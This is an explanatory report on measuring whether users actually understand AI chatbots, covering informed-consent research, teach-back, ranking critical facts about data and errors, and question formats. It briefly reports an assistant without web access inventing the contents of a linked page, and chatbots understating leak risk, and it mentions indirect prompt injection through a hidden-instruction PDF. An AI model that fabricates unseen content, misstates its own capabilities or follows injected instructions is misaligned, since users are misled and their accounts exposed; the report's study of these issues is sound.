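# Testing whether users understand an AI system, instead of counting clicks

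## What a click records and what understanding requires

Informed consent is permission from a person who knows what they are permitting. Most of the research on it comes from medicine. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, trace the idea to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Declaration of Helsinki of 1964. The international standard now requires researchers to get written consent before enrolling anyone in a trial. Companies that offer AI systems ask for something that looks similar. Before a person can use a chatbot or transcription service, the company typically shows a notice (any text, screen or message that tells users what the system does, where it fails or what it does with their data) and asks for a click on "I agree".

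An organization can hold two different kinds of record about a user. The usual kind is recorded agreement, which is a click, tick or signature kept as proof that the person accepted something. The other is demonstrated understanding, which is what the person shows they know by explaining, answering questions or doing a task, judged against a stated standard.

In an invented but ordinary case, Marta opens her pharmacy's chat assistant for the first time. The notice warns that the assistant can be wrong, that customers should check anything about doses with a pharmacist, and that staff may read conversations. She clicks "I agree" after four seconds. Then she pastes in her father's hospital letter, asks whether he can take ibuprofen with his new tablets, and acts on the answer. The pharmacy's log records her account, the time and the version of the notice. Suppose a pharmacist then phones and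 asks what she should do before acting on an answer about a dose, and who can read the letter. Marta replies that she doesn't need to do anything special, because the assistant uses the pharmacy's own records, and that nobody can read the letter, because the assistant is a computer. The log entry is accurate, since she did agree, but it is no evidence that she knew to check doses with a pharmacist or that staff may read the letter, and either misunderstanding could hurt her father.

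Real users also agree to things they have not understood. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) quizzed parents on an app's privacy policy. Of those who scored too low but were still free to agree, 97.3% agreed. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) had 275 Romanian adults read a description of a diagnostic procedure and answer eight questions about it. Those who would sign, those who would not and those who said it depended all scored about the same. This is modest evidence, because the participants were recruited through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal email, and none of them faced an actual procedure. A plausible explanation for the pattern is the legal scholar Brett Frischmann's argument, in *Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent*, that people meet so many of these buttons that clicking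 without reading becomes a sensible habit, which they then apply to everything.

### The parts of informed consent

Research ethics commonly divides informed consent into information (what the organization discloses), comprehension (what the person understands of it) and voluntariness (whether they were free to refuse). Marta's pharmacy gave her the information, but she didn't understand it. Whether she agreed voluntarily is arguable. She could have phoned the pharmacist instead, but if the pharmacy had closed its phone line, her click would have been much weaker evidence that she agreed freely. A test of understanding can't show whether someone was free to refuse. An employee whose manager insists on an AI scheduling tool may answer every question about it correctly and still have had no choice.

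Nguyen and colleagues use a longer list (voluntariness, capacity, disclosure, understanding and decision), and they require more than recall for understanding. The person has to comprehend the information and appreciate how it bears on their own situation. Users of AI systems can easily do the first without the second. Marta might have repeated the warning about wrong answers word for word and still not have suspected that the answer in front of her might be wrong.

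Comprehension depends partly on health literacy, which Tănase and colleagues define as the capacity to access, understand and use health-related information to make appropriate decisions. Someone deciding whether to paste a letter into a chatbot needs much the same abilities. *Health Literacy in Primary Care Practice* estimates that about 80 million US adults, more than a third, have limited health literacy.

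Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) point out in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* that the average consent form requires an 11th-grade reading level, while 54% of US adults read below a sixth-grade level. The people who wrote the forms created a large part of that mismatch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also pays attention to the information itself, and the heading on health literacy in its *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit, 3rd edition* is about making information easier for patients to find, understand and use.

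### How little a signature has guaranteed

Researchers have checked for decades whether people who signed consent forms understood them. Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, searched the medical literature from 1961 to 2006 and counted how many studies had found adequate understanding of each element of consent. Understanding was adequate for the aim of the research in 14 of 26 studies (54%), for randomization (the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment) in 4 of 8, and for the right to withdraw in 7 of 16 (44%).

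These percentages are shares of studies, but some papers misleadingly cite them as shares of people. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reports that 54% of participants understood the aim, 50% randomization, and 44% their ability to withdraw. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) likewise attributes to the review a finding that only half of participants understood. If 9 of 16 studies fell short on withdrawal, that does not show what fraction of patients knew they could leave. The count also depends on where the reviewers drew the line for "adequate" understanding.

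Nguyen and colleagues pooled 103 studies of clinical trials published up to 2013 and reported shares of people. The two sets of figures differ a lot on some elements.

| Element of consent | Studies that found adequate understanding, 1961–2006 (Falagas and colleagues) | Participants who understood, pooled estimate (Nguyen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the study | 14 of 26 (54%) | 69.6% |
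| Randomization | 4 of 8 (50%) | 52.1% |
| Voluntary participation | 7 of 15 (47%) | 74.7% |
| Right to withdraw | 7 of 16 (44%) | 75.8% |
| Risks | 8 of 16 (50%) | 67.0% |
| Benefits | 4 of 7 (57%) | 74.0% |

The right-hand column is the one to quote for claims about people. Its figures are less dire, but still poor for a process meant to inform. A quarter of participants did not know they could withdraw, and almost half did not understand randomization. Nguyen and colleagues also found no improvement over 30 years. Some participants had probably forgotten what they were told, because several of the studies questioned people months or years after they signed. But some studies found much worse understanding than the average. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes a nutrition survey in Western Ethiopia in which only 27% of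 participants knew they could withdraw.

Asking people whether they feel informed doesn't fix this either. It measures perceived understanding, or how well people say they understand, which tends to exceed their actual understanding. Emanuel and colleagues gave consent forms for a stroke drug trial to 334 US adults. Afterwards, 95.2% felt well or very well informed, but the average score on 14 questions was 71.4%. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report a clearer case among rheumatology patients in Argentina, where 51.4% rated their knowledge of the study as high but 14.3% showed a high level of knowledge on the test.

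The people who signed did not necessarily choose badly. Nishimura and colleagues reasonably point out that trust may matter more than comprehension to someone who joins a trial on their doctor's recommendation. That defense is weaker for Marta, who trusted the assistant even though the notice she accepted had told her not to.

### The teach-back loop

Clinicians have a method for catching the false yes. In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to say in their own words what they have just heard, explains again whatever came back wrong, and asks again. Combining the guidance from AHRQ with its training module, AHRQ's *Teach-back*, the loop runs like this:

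1. Pick two to four key points for the visit, put the most important first, and use plain language.
2. Explain one small piece. AHRQ calls the habit "chunk and check", and warns against saving all the checking for the end.
3. Ask an open question that the patient can answer without embarrassment, such as "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" "Do you understand?" does not count, because patients are likely to say yes whether they do or not.
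4. Listen for the patient's own words. They may look at a handout, since this is no memory test, but reading it aloud or parroting the clinician's phrases is not a teach-back.
5. If something comes back wrong, explain it a different way. Repeating the same message does not work.
6. Ask again, and keep going round until the patient can describe the point correctly. Then move on to the next piece.

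When a patient has to carry out a task, the clinician asks them to demonstrate it instead of describing it, because many patients who correctly say when and how much medicine to take make mistakes when asked to measure out the dose. This report uses the term "show-back" for what AHRQ calls "show-me".

AHRQ's module illustrates the loop with a girl called Anna who has an ear infection. In the first version, the clinician prescribes an antibiotic three times a day, asks Anna's mother if she has any questions, and hears "No". In the second version, the clinician asks the mother what she will need to do at home. She gets the instructions right, then mentions that Anna is at school at lunchtime and the school does not like giving medicines. The clinician changes the prescription to two doses a day. The open question revealed a problem that a quiz on the instructions would have missed, because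 the mother understood them but could not carry them out.

According to the module, teach-back tests the explanation, not the patient. Its short quiz for clinicians on the purpose of teach-back includes "to test the patient" as a wrong answer. If a patient teaches back incorrectly, the clinician should always assume that the teaching was insufficient. By that rule, Marta's two wrong answers point to a problem with the pharmacy's notice. AHRQ says that clinicians report spending about a minute on teach-back once they are used to it, but only controlled trials can show how much it improves understanding.

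### Improving a notice and deciding about a person

AHRQ has also used teach-back to help decide whether someone can join a study. In its 2009 consent toolkit for minimal-risk research, excerpted in *AHRQ toolkit provides examples of 'teach-back'* (2009), researchers ask volunteers about the study's goal, its risks, who will see their information and what happens if they change their mind. The researcher takes the blame for any wrong answer and explains again. Researchers should not enroll a volunteer who still cannot comprehend the study after repeated attempts, and they document that the teach-back took place.

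Anyone building a test for an AI product needs to decide early whether it is meant to improve the notice or to make a decision about one user. The same questions may serve both purposes, but each purpose requires different evidence.

To improve a notice, the organization gives a sample of people a comprehension check (a short set of questions about the notice with right or wrong answers) and looks at the group's results. Emanuel and colleagues did this with their consent forms, randomly assigning people to a 21-page original, a 14-page rewrite or a 3-page summary. Average scores were 65.7% for the original, 79.3% for the rewrite and 69.3% for the summary. The scores did not affect anyone's access to anything.

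Comparing results like these across studies runs into a problem of units. The tests that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed had anywhere from 8 to 80 questions, so a gain of three points could be huge or trivial. The usual remedy is the standardized mean difference (SMD), the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores:

SMD = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

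The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. On Tănase and colleagues' eight-question test, people without a healthcare background averaged 6.86 and people with one averaged 6.22, a gap of 0.64 points. The two groups' standard deviations, 1.43 and 1.93, combine to about 1.48 when the larger group gets more weight. Dividing 0.64 by 1.48 gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.43. A 100-question test with a gap of 8 points and a standard deviation of 18.5 would give the same figure. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.43 means the average member of the higher-scoring group did better than roughly two-thirds of the other group.

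An SMD is easy to over-read. It is not a percentage of people, and it depends on the spread as much as on the gap. Had everyone in the Romanian study scored within a narrower band, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same 0.64 points would have come out as an SMD of 0.8. (The finding itself is shaky, since only 23 of the participants had a healthcare background.)

Deciding whether one person has understood requires a pass mark, the score that counts as understanding. The organization may also add a gate, a rule that nobody can consent or proceed until they reach the pass mark. Short tests are much less dependable for judging one person than for measuring a group. If a quiz has six questions and a pass mark of five, a user with an 80% chance of getting each question right will fail about one time in three by chance. But if 300 such users take the quiz, their average score will almost always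 be within two percentage points of 80%. A short test can therefore be good enough to show that a notice needs rewriting but too imprecise to justify turning anyone away. Ma and colleagues describe a middle course, which is to use the check for diagnosis. It flags that a person has agreed without understanding and prompts another explanation, but it need not block them.

### Demonstrably informed consent

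Frischmann and Vardi (2025), in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, propose replacing assent and informed consent in contract and privacy law with what they call demonstrably informed consent. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, define this standard by its burden of proof, which requires the party that drafts and designs the consent mechanism to generate reliable evidence that the individual actually understands the consequential terms they agree to. Ma and colleagues add that the evidence should also cover the person's intention to consent and date from the moment the organization sought consent.

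Because the definition covers only "consequential" terms, users would not have to understand every clause, and which terms count would vary with the setting. Nancy Kim, reviewing the 2025 article for Jotwell, describes the proposal as replacing consumers' duty to read terms with a duty on firms to teach them. The proposal is not current law. European data protection rules require a company to prove that a user consented, but not to verify that the user understood.

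The obvious objection is cost. Frischmann and Rajtmajer answer that companies already run comprehension tests in online ethics training, so the tools exist and are affordable. That is a fair answer, although an employee on paid time will put up with more than a customer who can close the tab. Other privacy scholars would give up on consent and directly regulate what companies may do with data. The new standard does not really resolve their objection where users have no alternative to the service. Where users do have one, the standard would change what counts as proof. Marta's pharmacy could no longer rely on its log entry. Before she pasted in the letter, it would need her answer to the question of who can read it.

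## Deciding which facts about the AI system users must understand

The pharmacy could ask Marta who can read the letter, which company built the assistant, or how many languages it handles. Few customers will answer twenty questions before using the assistant, so whoever builds the test has to choose. The questions worth keeping are about critical facts. A fact is critical if getting it wrong would change what a user does. Marta might have blacked out her father's name had she known that staff could read the letter, but knowing which company built the assistant would probably have made no difference to her.

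The procedure has five steps:

1. List the decisions that a user makes with the system. For a chatbot these include what to type, whether to act on an answer, whether to check it first, which settings to change, what to delete and which accounts to connect.
2. Beside each decision, write down the facts that would change it.
3. Find out which of those facts people get wrong. Interview a few users to learn what they believe, then survey more to learn how many believe it.
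4. Rank the facts by how much harm the false belief can do and by how common it is.
5. Keep five to eight. The number is a rule of thumb: enough to cover both wrong answers and personal data, and few enough that people will finish.

Starting from users' decisions keeps a builder from testing whatever the lawyers put in the notice. Usage surveys show which decisions come up most. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information and a quarter or fewer used them for medical advice.

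The facts should come from the engineers who run the product and from its current policies, never from the chatbot. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a real conversation in which a user asked an assistant without web access to look at a linked page. The assistant replied with "key points" from the page, which it could not open. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* (2026), the legal scholar Théodore Christakis reports asking five leading chatbots whether an unpublished idea typed into a chat could leak to other users. All five called the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions that would make little sense if the risk were that low.

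### What users believe about the answers

Most users have heard that chatbots make things up, but they don't know how to tell when it has happened. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people at a London university use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out. They knew that chatbots invent answers, and many said that anything with real consequences needed checking. But when an answer linked to sources, most took the links as proof and did not open them.

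One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. She trusted a link because its address ended in .org.uk, but when the interviewer prompted her to open it, it led to a training course, named after sage and thyme, on how to talk to people in distress. She was confused but still thought the answer sounded logical. Other participants said they would check an answer on a search engine, although Copilot had already looked in roughly the same place.

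The study had only 20 participants, 17 of them women and most of them young, and they came from a university, where people learn to trust footnotes. So it can't show how common the false belief is, but it is better evidence that the belief exists and of the form it takes. Asking these participants what a link proves would have revealed the misunderstanding in most of them, while asking whether AI can make mistakes would have revealed it in almost none.

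Users also misjudge what the system can do. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect something the assistant could not do. In 221 of them, the user expected it to access the web, and the assistant explicitly corrected the user in only about a quarter of those conversations. The 450 are only about 4% of the conversations screened, though the automated screening probably missed some. A prompt is also indirect evidence of what a user believes, since some users may have been testing whether a request would work.

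### What users believe about their data

Surveys disagree about how many people know that companies train their models on chats. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 UK adults in June and July 2024, all of whom used a chatbot at least weekly. Most did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) found that 75.8% of 211 UK users had already heard of the practice. They suspect that their participants were thinking of a company using data to improve an app, not a model that keeps traces of what people typed.

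Malki and colleagues showed participants an unbranded mock-up of a settings screen and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Of the participants, 54% correctly answered that new chats would stay out of training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from their past chats, and 10% thought opting out did nothing. So the vague fact that companies train on chats seems well known, but the effect of opting out, which bears on users' decisions, does not.

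The same thing happens with human review. When asked whether a company's staff might read a user's chats, 91.0% of participants said it was possible, but only 39.8% had heard of it before the survey. Asking "could this happen?" in a test would make nearly everyone look informed. General suspicion is common and does not seem to protect people much. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that 82% of 300 US ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, and that users on average doubted the conversations would stay private. Still, 47% discussed their health with ChatGPT. A person can distrust a company without knowing who reads their chats or how long the company keeps them.

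Deletion is the topic on which users most often act on their beliefs. In Malki and colleagues' survey, 88% expected the company to permanently erase a deleted chat within days, and 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from the chat just as quickly. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) covers people who talk to chatbots for emotional support. Among participants who saw a control for deleting a conversation, 46% had used one. Only 14% of those who saw a training opt-out had used it, and the most common worry about the opt-out was confusion over how training works. Some people are unsure how to delete a chat. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports interviews with 18 women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Their ideas about how to delete ranged from changing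 a setting to closing the browser or asking the chatbot to do it.

Chatbot memory, which carries details from one conversation into another, confuses people in several ways. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, all under 30, about memory in ChatGPT. Many thought it lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought that whatever ChatGPT remembered was used to train the model. One participant who did AI research had never used the feature and could not explain it.

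There is much less evidence on connected apps, such as an email account that the user links to the chatbot. The nearest figure comes from Malki and colleagues, who found that only 25% of their participants had ever considered that a browser extension for improving prompts might leak those prompts.

Surveys by companies that sell privacy products are useful mainly as leads. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) of 1,944 US adults, conducted in June 2026, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. But DuckDuckGo promotes its own private chat service on the same page, and its sample included people who do not use chatbots. Malki and colleagues' independent survey found a smaller gap on the first point, as 46% of users had already considered that the authorities might use someone's chats as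 evidence. The lead was worth following, but the better estimate is that roughly half of users had not thought of this, rather than three-quarters.

### What the main providers do with chats

Whether a user's belief is false depends on what the company does. The comparison below covers personal accounts. For ChatGPT, it uses OpenAI's help pages *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Memory in ChatGPT*, along with its overview of how it handles consumer data. For Gemini, it uses Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The last column relies on Christakis, who compared the policies and screens of all five chatbots.

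| Question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude, Grok and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on chats unless the user opts out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can staff or contractors read chats? | Yes, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, model improvement | Yes; some review for safety continues after an opt-out | Yes |
| What can remain after the user deletes a chat? | Separate saved memories, and chats that OpenAI has de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons; the rest goes within 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | Varies by provider |
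| Can rating an answer undo an opt-out for that chat? | Yes, for the whole conversation | Yes, for up to the last 24 hours of chats | Yes, at one or more of the three |
| Can chats influence ads? | Yes, for some US users | No | Anthropic presents Claude as ad-free |

Several of these answers are hard to turn into a simple question. For example, OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, but past chats can still affect which ads a user sees. Christakis describes a test of ads in ChatGPT that began in February 2026 for US adults on the two cheapest plans. Personalization is on by default, and if memory is also on, the system uses past chats to choose the ads. Users who believe that advertisers cannot read their chats are right, but they may be wrong if they also believe that their chats don't affect the ads.

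The same belief can be nearly right about one product and wrong about another. Someone who expects a deleted chat to disappear within days is only a little too optimistic about most ChatGPT conversations, but may be wrong by up to three years about a Gemini conversation that a reviewer has read. Error rates from a general survey therefore need checking against the product before anyone uses them in a ranking.

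### A worked ranking for a general chatbot

Take an invented chatbot that searches the web when it judges that it needs to, remembers details between chats, and trains on conversations by default. Contractors read a sample of its chats, and the company keeps those for three years. Its builders have a list of ten candidate facts. They estimate what percentage of users get each one wrong. They also score the harm from acting on the false belief, allowing for how rarely it happens, from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (serious injury or a loss that nobody can undo). Then they multiply:

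score = percentage of users who are wrong × harm

The percentages are illustrative, though some are based on the surveys above. For example, the figure for staff reading chats is 60% because about that share of Malki and colleagues' participants had not heard of it. The harm scores are invented.

Three of the ten candidates score too low to keep. Perhaps 80% of users don't know that rating an answer sends the whole chat for training, but the harm is only 1, so this fact scores 80 (80% × 1). The belief that opting out removes past chats from the model scores 70 (35% × 2). Seymour and colleagues found that people commonly expect the same question to get the same answer later, and that belief scores 50 (50% × 1).

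Near the cutoff, a one-point difference in judging harm can decide whether a fact makes the list. The memory fact scores 105, but with a harm score of 2 instead of 3 it would score 70 and drop off the list. With a harm score of 2 instead of 1, the rating fact would rise from 80 to 160, above three of the facts in the table. Several people should therefore score harm separately before comparing notes. If they can't agree about a fact near the cutoff, the list has room for an eighth fact.

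Multiplication also undervalues rare but severe errors. If only 10% of users wrongly believed that the chatbot always says when it is unsure, the fact that it doesn't would score 50 and drop out, even though this is the mistake that could put Marta's father in hospital. A sensible extra rule is to keep any fact with a harm score of 5 unless almost nobody gets it wrong.

| Critical fact | False belief it targets | Wrong | Harm | Score |
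|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linked source may not support the answer | "It gave a source, so it must be right" | 70% | 4 | 280 |
| Copies and saved memories can outlast a deleted chat | "Once I delete a chat, it's gone" | 85% | 3 | 255 |
| Staff or contractors may read chats | "Only the computer sees this" | 60% | 4 | 240 |
| Courts and police can obtain chats | "This is confidential, like talking to my doctor" | 55% | 3 | 165 |
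| An answer can sound certain and be wrong | "It would tell me if it didn't know" | 30% | 5 | 150 |
| The company trains on chats unless the user switches this off | "It only uses my chats to answer me" | 45% | 3 | 135 |
| Details from one chat can turn up in another | "Every new chat starts from nothing" | 35% | 3 | 105 |

The false beliefs in the second column should use words from user interviews, because they will become the wrong answers if the builders choose a multiple-choice format. A wrong answer that nobody believes makes a question too easy to be useful.

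### Systems that act on a user's accounts

Users of a chatbot that can send email or place orders also have to decide what to let it do unsupervised and which accounts to let it access. Four facts are usually worth considering as candidates for what users must understand.

The system can do something the user did not intend. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly making purchases or sharing data with third parties, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely and interrupt if needed. Users may wrongly believe that the system will always ask first. If Marta's assistant could reorder prescriptions, the pharmacy would want to know whether she realized that it might order the wrong one, and whether she knew if a pharmacist would see the order before it went out.

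People other than the user can steer an AI system. Grosse and Ebert describe an employee who uploads a PDF from outside the company to a chatbot that has access to office software and email. If the PDF contains hidden instructions, a vulnerable system may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Users who believe that the system takes instructions only from them have no reason to hesitate before asking it to handle a stranger's attachment.

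Disconnecting an account from ChatGPT stops only future access. OpenAI explains that past conversations still contain any data retrieved from the connected app. To remove that data, the user also has to delete those conversations, according to OpenAI's guidance on deleting chats.

When Gemini passes information to an outside service, that service handles it under its own privacy policy, and deleting the activity in Gemini does not delete what that service has saved.

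The builders will have to measure how many of their users get these facts wrong, since the surveys above mostly asked about conversations. Tran and colleagues' participants were on average unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, even in return for a $200-a-month subscription, but people who do connect their accounts are presumably less wary. Only five to eight facts can be kept from these four and the original seven. On a system that spends money, the risk of an unintended purchase will probably replace the fact about training.

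### Keeping each fact true of the product

A test teaches as well as measures, because people who get a question wrong usually see the answer marked correct afterwards. If that answer is false for the product they are using, they learn something false about it.

The most common mistake is to treat the training cutoff as a limit on what every AI system can report. A language model learns from data collected up to some date, so guides to AI often warn that a chatbot knows nothing after it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds versions of this warning in the rules that academic publishers set for authors. He objects that its accuracy depends on whether the system relies only on what it learned in training or also looks up current information. A system that searches the web can report this morning's news. Users who learned from a quiz that it couldn't might ignore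 a correct warning about a drug recall. Users of a system with search should understand that it sometimes answers without searching, and that those answers may be out of date.

The correct answer to a question about an AI system's memory can depend on the product and its settings. Lin lists two opposite errors, believing that a chatbot remembers everything about a user and believing that it remembers nothing. Lin suggests asking where a given product stores information and how it reuses it. By that standard, some of Zhang and colleagues' participants were less wrong than they seem. OpenAI may use what ChatGPT remembers to improve its models if the user has left the training setting on, so a quiz that marked "my memories may go into training" as false would be wrong for many ChatGPT users.

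Some facts also depend on the user's plan. By default, OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, so an employee needs different answers about training for a company account and a personal account. Each entry on the list should therefore include the product, plan and settings the fact applies to, the document or engineer that confirmed it, and the date.

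The builders must return to the first step when the system gets a new ability (search, memory, connected accounts, acting without approval), a new group of users, or a new default for training, retention, human review or advertising. If the company swaps the underlying model, the facts about data may still be true, but the builders should check again how the system goes wrong and whether its links support its answers. They should also review the list when a false belief has become rare, because another question could replace the one about that belief.

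Such changes happen often enough to make test questions outdated. When Malki and colleagues wrote their survey, the OpenAI policy they quoted required users to turn off chat history to opt out of training. ChatGPT users can now opt out and keep their history, according to OpenAI's current page on data controls. Gemini users generally cannot, according to Christakis, so "opting out costs you your saved chats" is now false for ChatGPT and broadly true for Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began training on consumer chats by default in September 2025. A question written that August with "Claude does not train on your chats unless you agree" as the right answer would have been teaching users something false within weeks.

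## Choosing how to ask: self-report, quiz, own words, scenario or demonstration

The same person can pass or fail on the same fact depending on the form of the question. Suppose Dev has just started using the invented chatbot from the worked ranking. He skimmed its notice, remembers something about a training setting, and believes the company needs his permission to use his chats for anything other than answering him. In fact, the company may train on his chats unless he turns this off. The table below shows seven ways to test him on this fact.

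| Format | Question | Answer that passes | Dev's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Do you understand how we use your chats? | None, as there is nothing to mark | "Yes" |
| True/false | The company may train on your chats unless you turn this off. | True | "True" (it sounds like the notice) |
| Multiple choice | When may the company train on your chats? Never; only if I turn training on; unless I turn training off; always | Unless I turn training off | "Only if I turn training on" |
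| Own words | A friend is about to try this chatbot. What would you tell them about training and their chats? | "They can train on your chats unless you switch that off" | "There's a setting for that" |
| Scenario | Ana opens an account, changes no settings and pastes in a chapter of her unpublished novel. May the company train on it? | Yes, because she has not turned training off | "No, she never gave permission" |
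| Prediction | You have never opened the settings. Is the training switch on or off? | On | "Off" |
| Show-back | Set up this account so that the company won't train on new chats. | Finds the switch and turns it off | Changes nothing, because "it's off already" |

Dev appears informed on both the self-report and the true/false question. His own-words answer is ambiguous until someone asks him what he meant. The other four formats reveal his mistake. Consent researchers have found a similar pattern among real people, though the differences between formats depend partly on how the questions are worded.

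### Asking people whether they understand

Self-report takes one tap and needs no marking, but it identifies only people who know they are confused and are willing to say so. Coleman (2026), in *Does that make sense?*, gives several reasons why confused patients say they understand. Many are ashamed of not following, and many think they know medical terms that they cannot explain. Dev has no doctor to feel embarrassed in front of, but he has to press a button to reach the chatbot, which gives him another reason to say he understands.

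O’ Sullivan, Feeney and colleagues (2021), in *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, surveyed 169 people in Ireland and the UK who had taken part in research, and 156 (92%) said they had understood their study at least fairly well. In a separate survey, 56% of 115 research staff worried about whether participants had understood complex information. Nobody tested the participants, so we can't tell from the surveys who was right. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, describe a study that tested patients' understanding of hospital discharge instructions. Most patients did not fully understand at least one area, and most of those patients did not know it.

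Self-report is still useful when testers say they don't understand something. If a fifth of them say they can't follow the paragraph about training, the builders can rewrite it before paying for any other kind of test.

### True/false and multiple choice

Fixed-choice questions take more work to write than self-report questions, but software marks them instantly and they are quick to answer. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*. One 34-item questionnaire that patients filled in themselves took 7.2 minutes on average, while a 26-item one that interviewers read aloud took 22.4 minutes.

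Multiple-choice questions put the right answer on the page. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that they measure whether people recognize the content of a consent form, not whether they recall it. Recognition is enough if the app displays "we may train on this chat" beside the text box. But if the only mention was in a notice the user saw three weeks ago, they have to remember it unprompted while thinking about something else.

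True/false questions work especially badly with people who agree with anything that sounds official. Dev would have failed one with the statement "The company trains on your chats only if you turn this on", because he believes that. Multiple choice revealed his mistake for the same reason. But someone who had never heard of a training setting would learn from the options that one exists.

### Explaining a fact in one's own words

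People who can pick out the right answer often can't produce it. In a South African study from 2006, researchers tested 59 people, most of them potential candidates for early HIV vaccine trials, on seven topics, including placebos and the right to withdraw. Each person rated their own understanding, judged three true/false statements on each topic, said what would or should happen to a fictional volunteer, and described the trial as if to a friend. aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials* reports that 86% showed adequate understanding by self-rating, 82% on the true/false statements, 69% in their own words and 67% on the scenarios.

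The quicker formats missed some dangerous errors. One participant passed the true/false statements about placebos but then said that the placebo and the vaccine "both protect". Another was marked as understanding false positives, which occur because the vaccine can make an uninfected person test positive for HIV. Asked to explain such a result, this participant said it meant that the woman "was not faithful".

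The four percentages are not fully comparable, because the researchers had to decide what counted as good enough in each format. A stricter standard for spoken answers would have widened the gap by itself.

Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, found that the question format also affects which topics people seem to understand least. They asked the same 35 adults closed and open questions about four difficult ideas. Scores were lower on the open questions for all four. The risk of a false positive test scored highest of the four on the closed questions (0.84 out of 1) but lowest on the open ones (0.4), while the need for contraception scored lowest on the closed questions (0.73) and highest on the open ones (0.6). A team that relied on the closed questions would have rewritten the explanation of contraception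 when the explanation of false positives needed more work.

Total scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.62, so a person's rank on one only roughly predicted their rank on the other. On three of the four ideas, scores in the open format also followed years of education more closely than scores in the other format did. Schooling may help people understand, but it may also just give them practice at explaining, which is a reason not to turn users away because of a clumsy typed paragraph.

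People score lower on open questions than on closed ones partly because the open questions are too broad. In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) read 80 women in Tanzania the same consent form for a made-up trial of a pill to prevent HIV. Half then answered 39 true/false questions, and the other half answered open questions covering the same 39 points. The true/false group scored 32.4 on average and the open-question group 23.8, a standardized mean difference of about 1.3.

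The open-question and true/false groups differed most on the benefits of taking part. Women asked a single open question, with a few prompts, mentioned 3.6 of the eight benefits on average, while the true/false group got 6.6 right. On voluntary participation, each of the three points had its own open question, and the open group did slightly better (2.4 against 2.2). MacQueen and colleagues suspect that a broad question works badly when people have to recall many points, and they add that social norms may have made some women reticent.

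A builder should write one open question for each critical fact. With a single broad question such as "What should your friend know about this chatbot?", a user might fail on facts they know but didn't think to mention.

The main drawback of the format is the time needed for marking. If 300 testers each explain seven facts, one marker spending half a minute on each of the 2,100 answers needs 17.5 hours. Adding a second marker to check for consistency doubles that. Written standards make marking faster and fairer. For the training fact, the builders might give two points for an answer that includes both the default and the switch, one for an answer that includes either, and none for an answer that contradicts the fact. Dev's answer, "There's a setting for that," earns one point and is followed by the question, "What happens if you never touch it?"

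### Scenarios and predictions

A scenario asks people to use a fact instead of repeating it, and it can be as short as one true/false question. Chan, Silberman and colleagues (2025), in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, gave 175 young patients and caregivers at a Toronto hospital 12 true/false questions about a patient registry. They got about 90% of the 11 factual questions right, but only about 35% correctly answered the twelfth, which asked whether they themselves were eligible to join.

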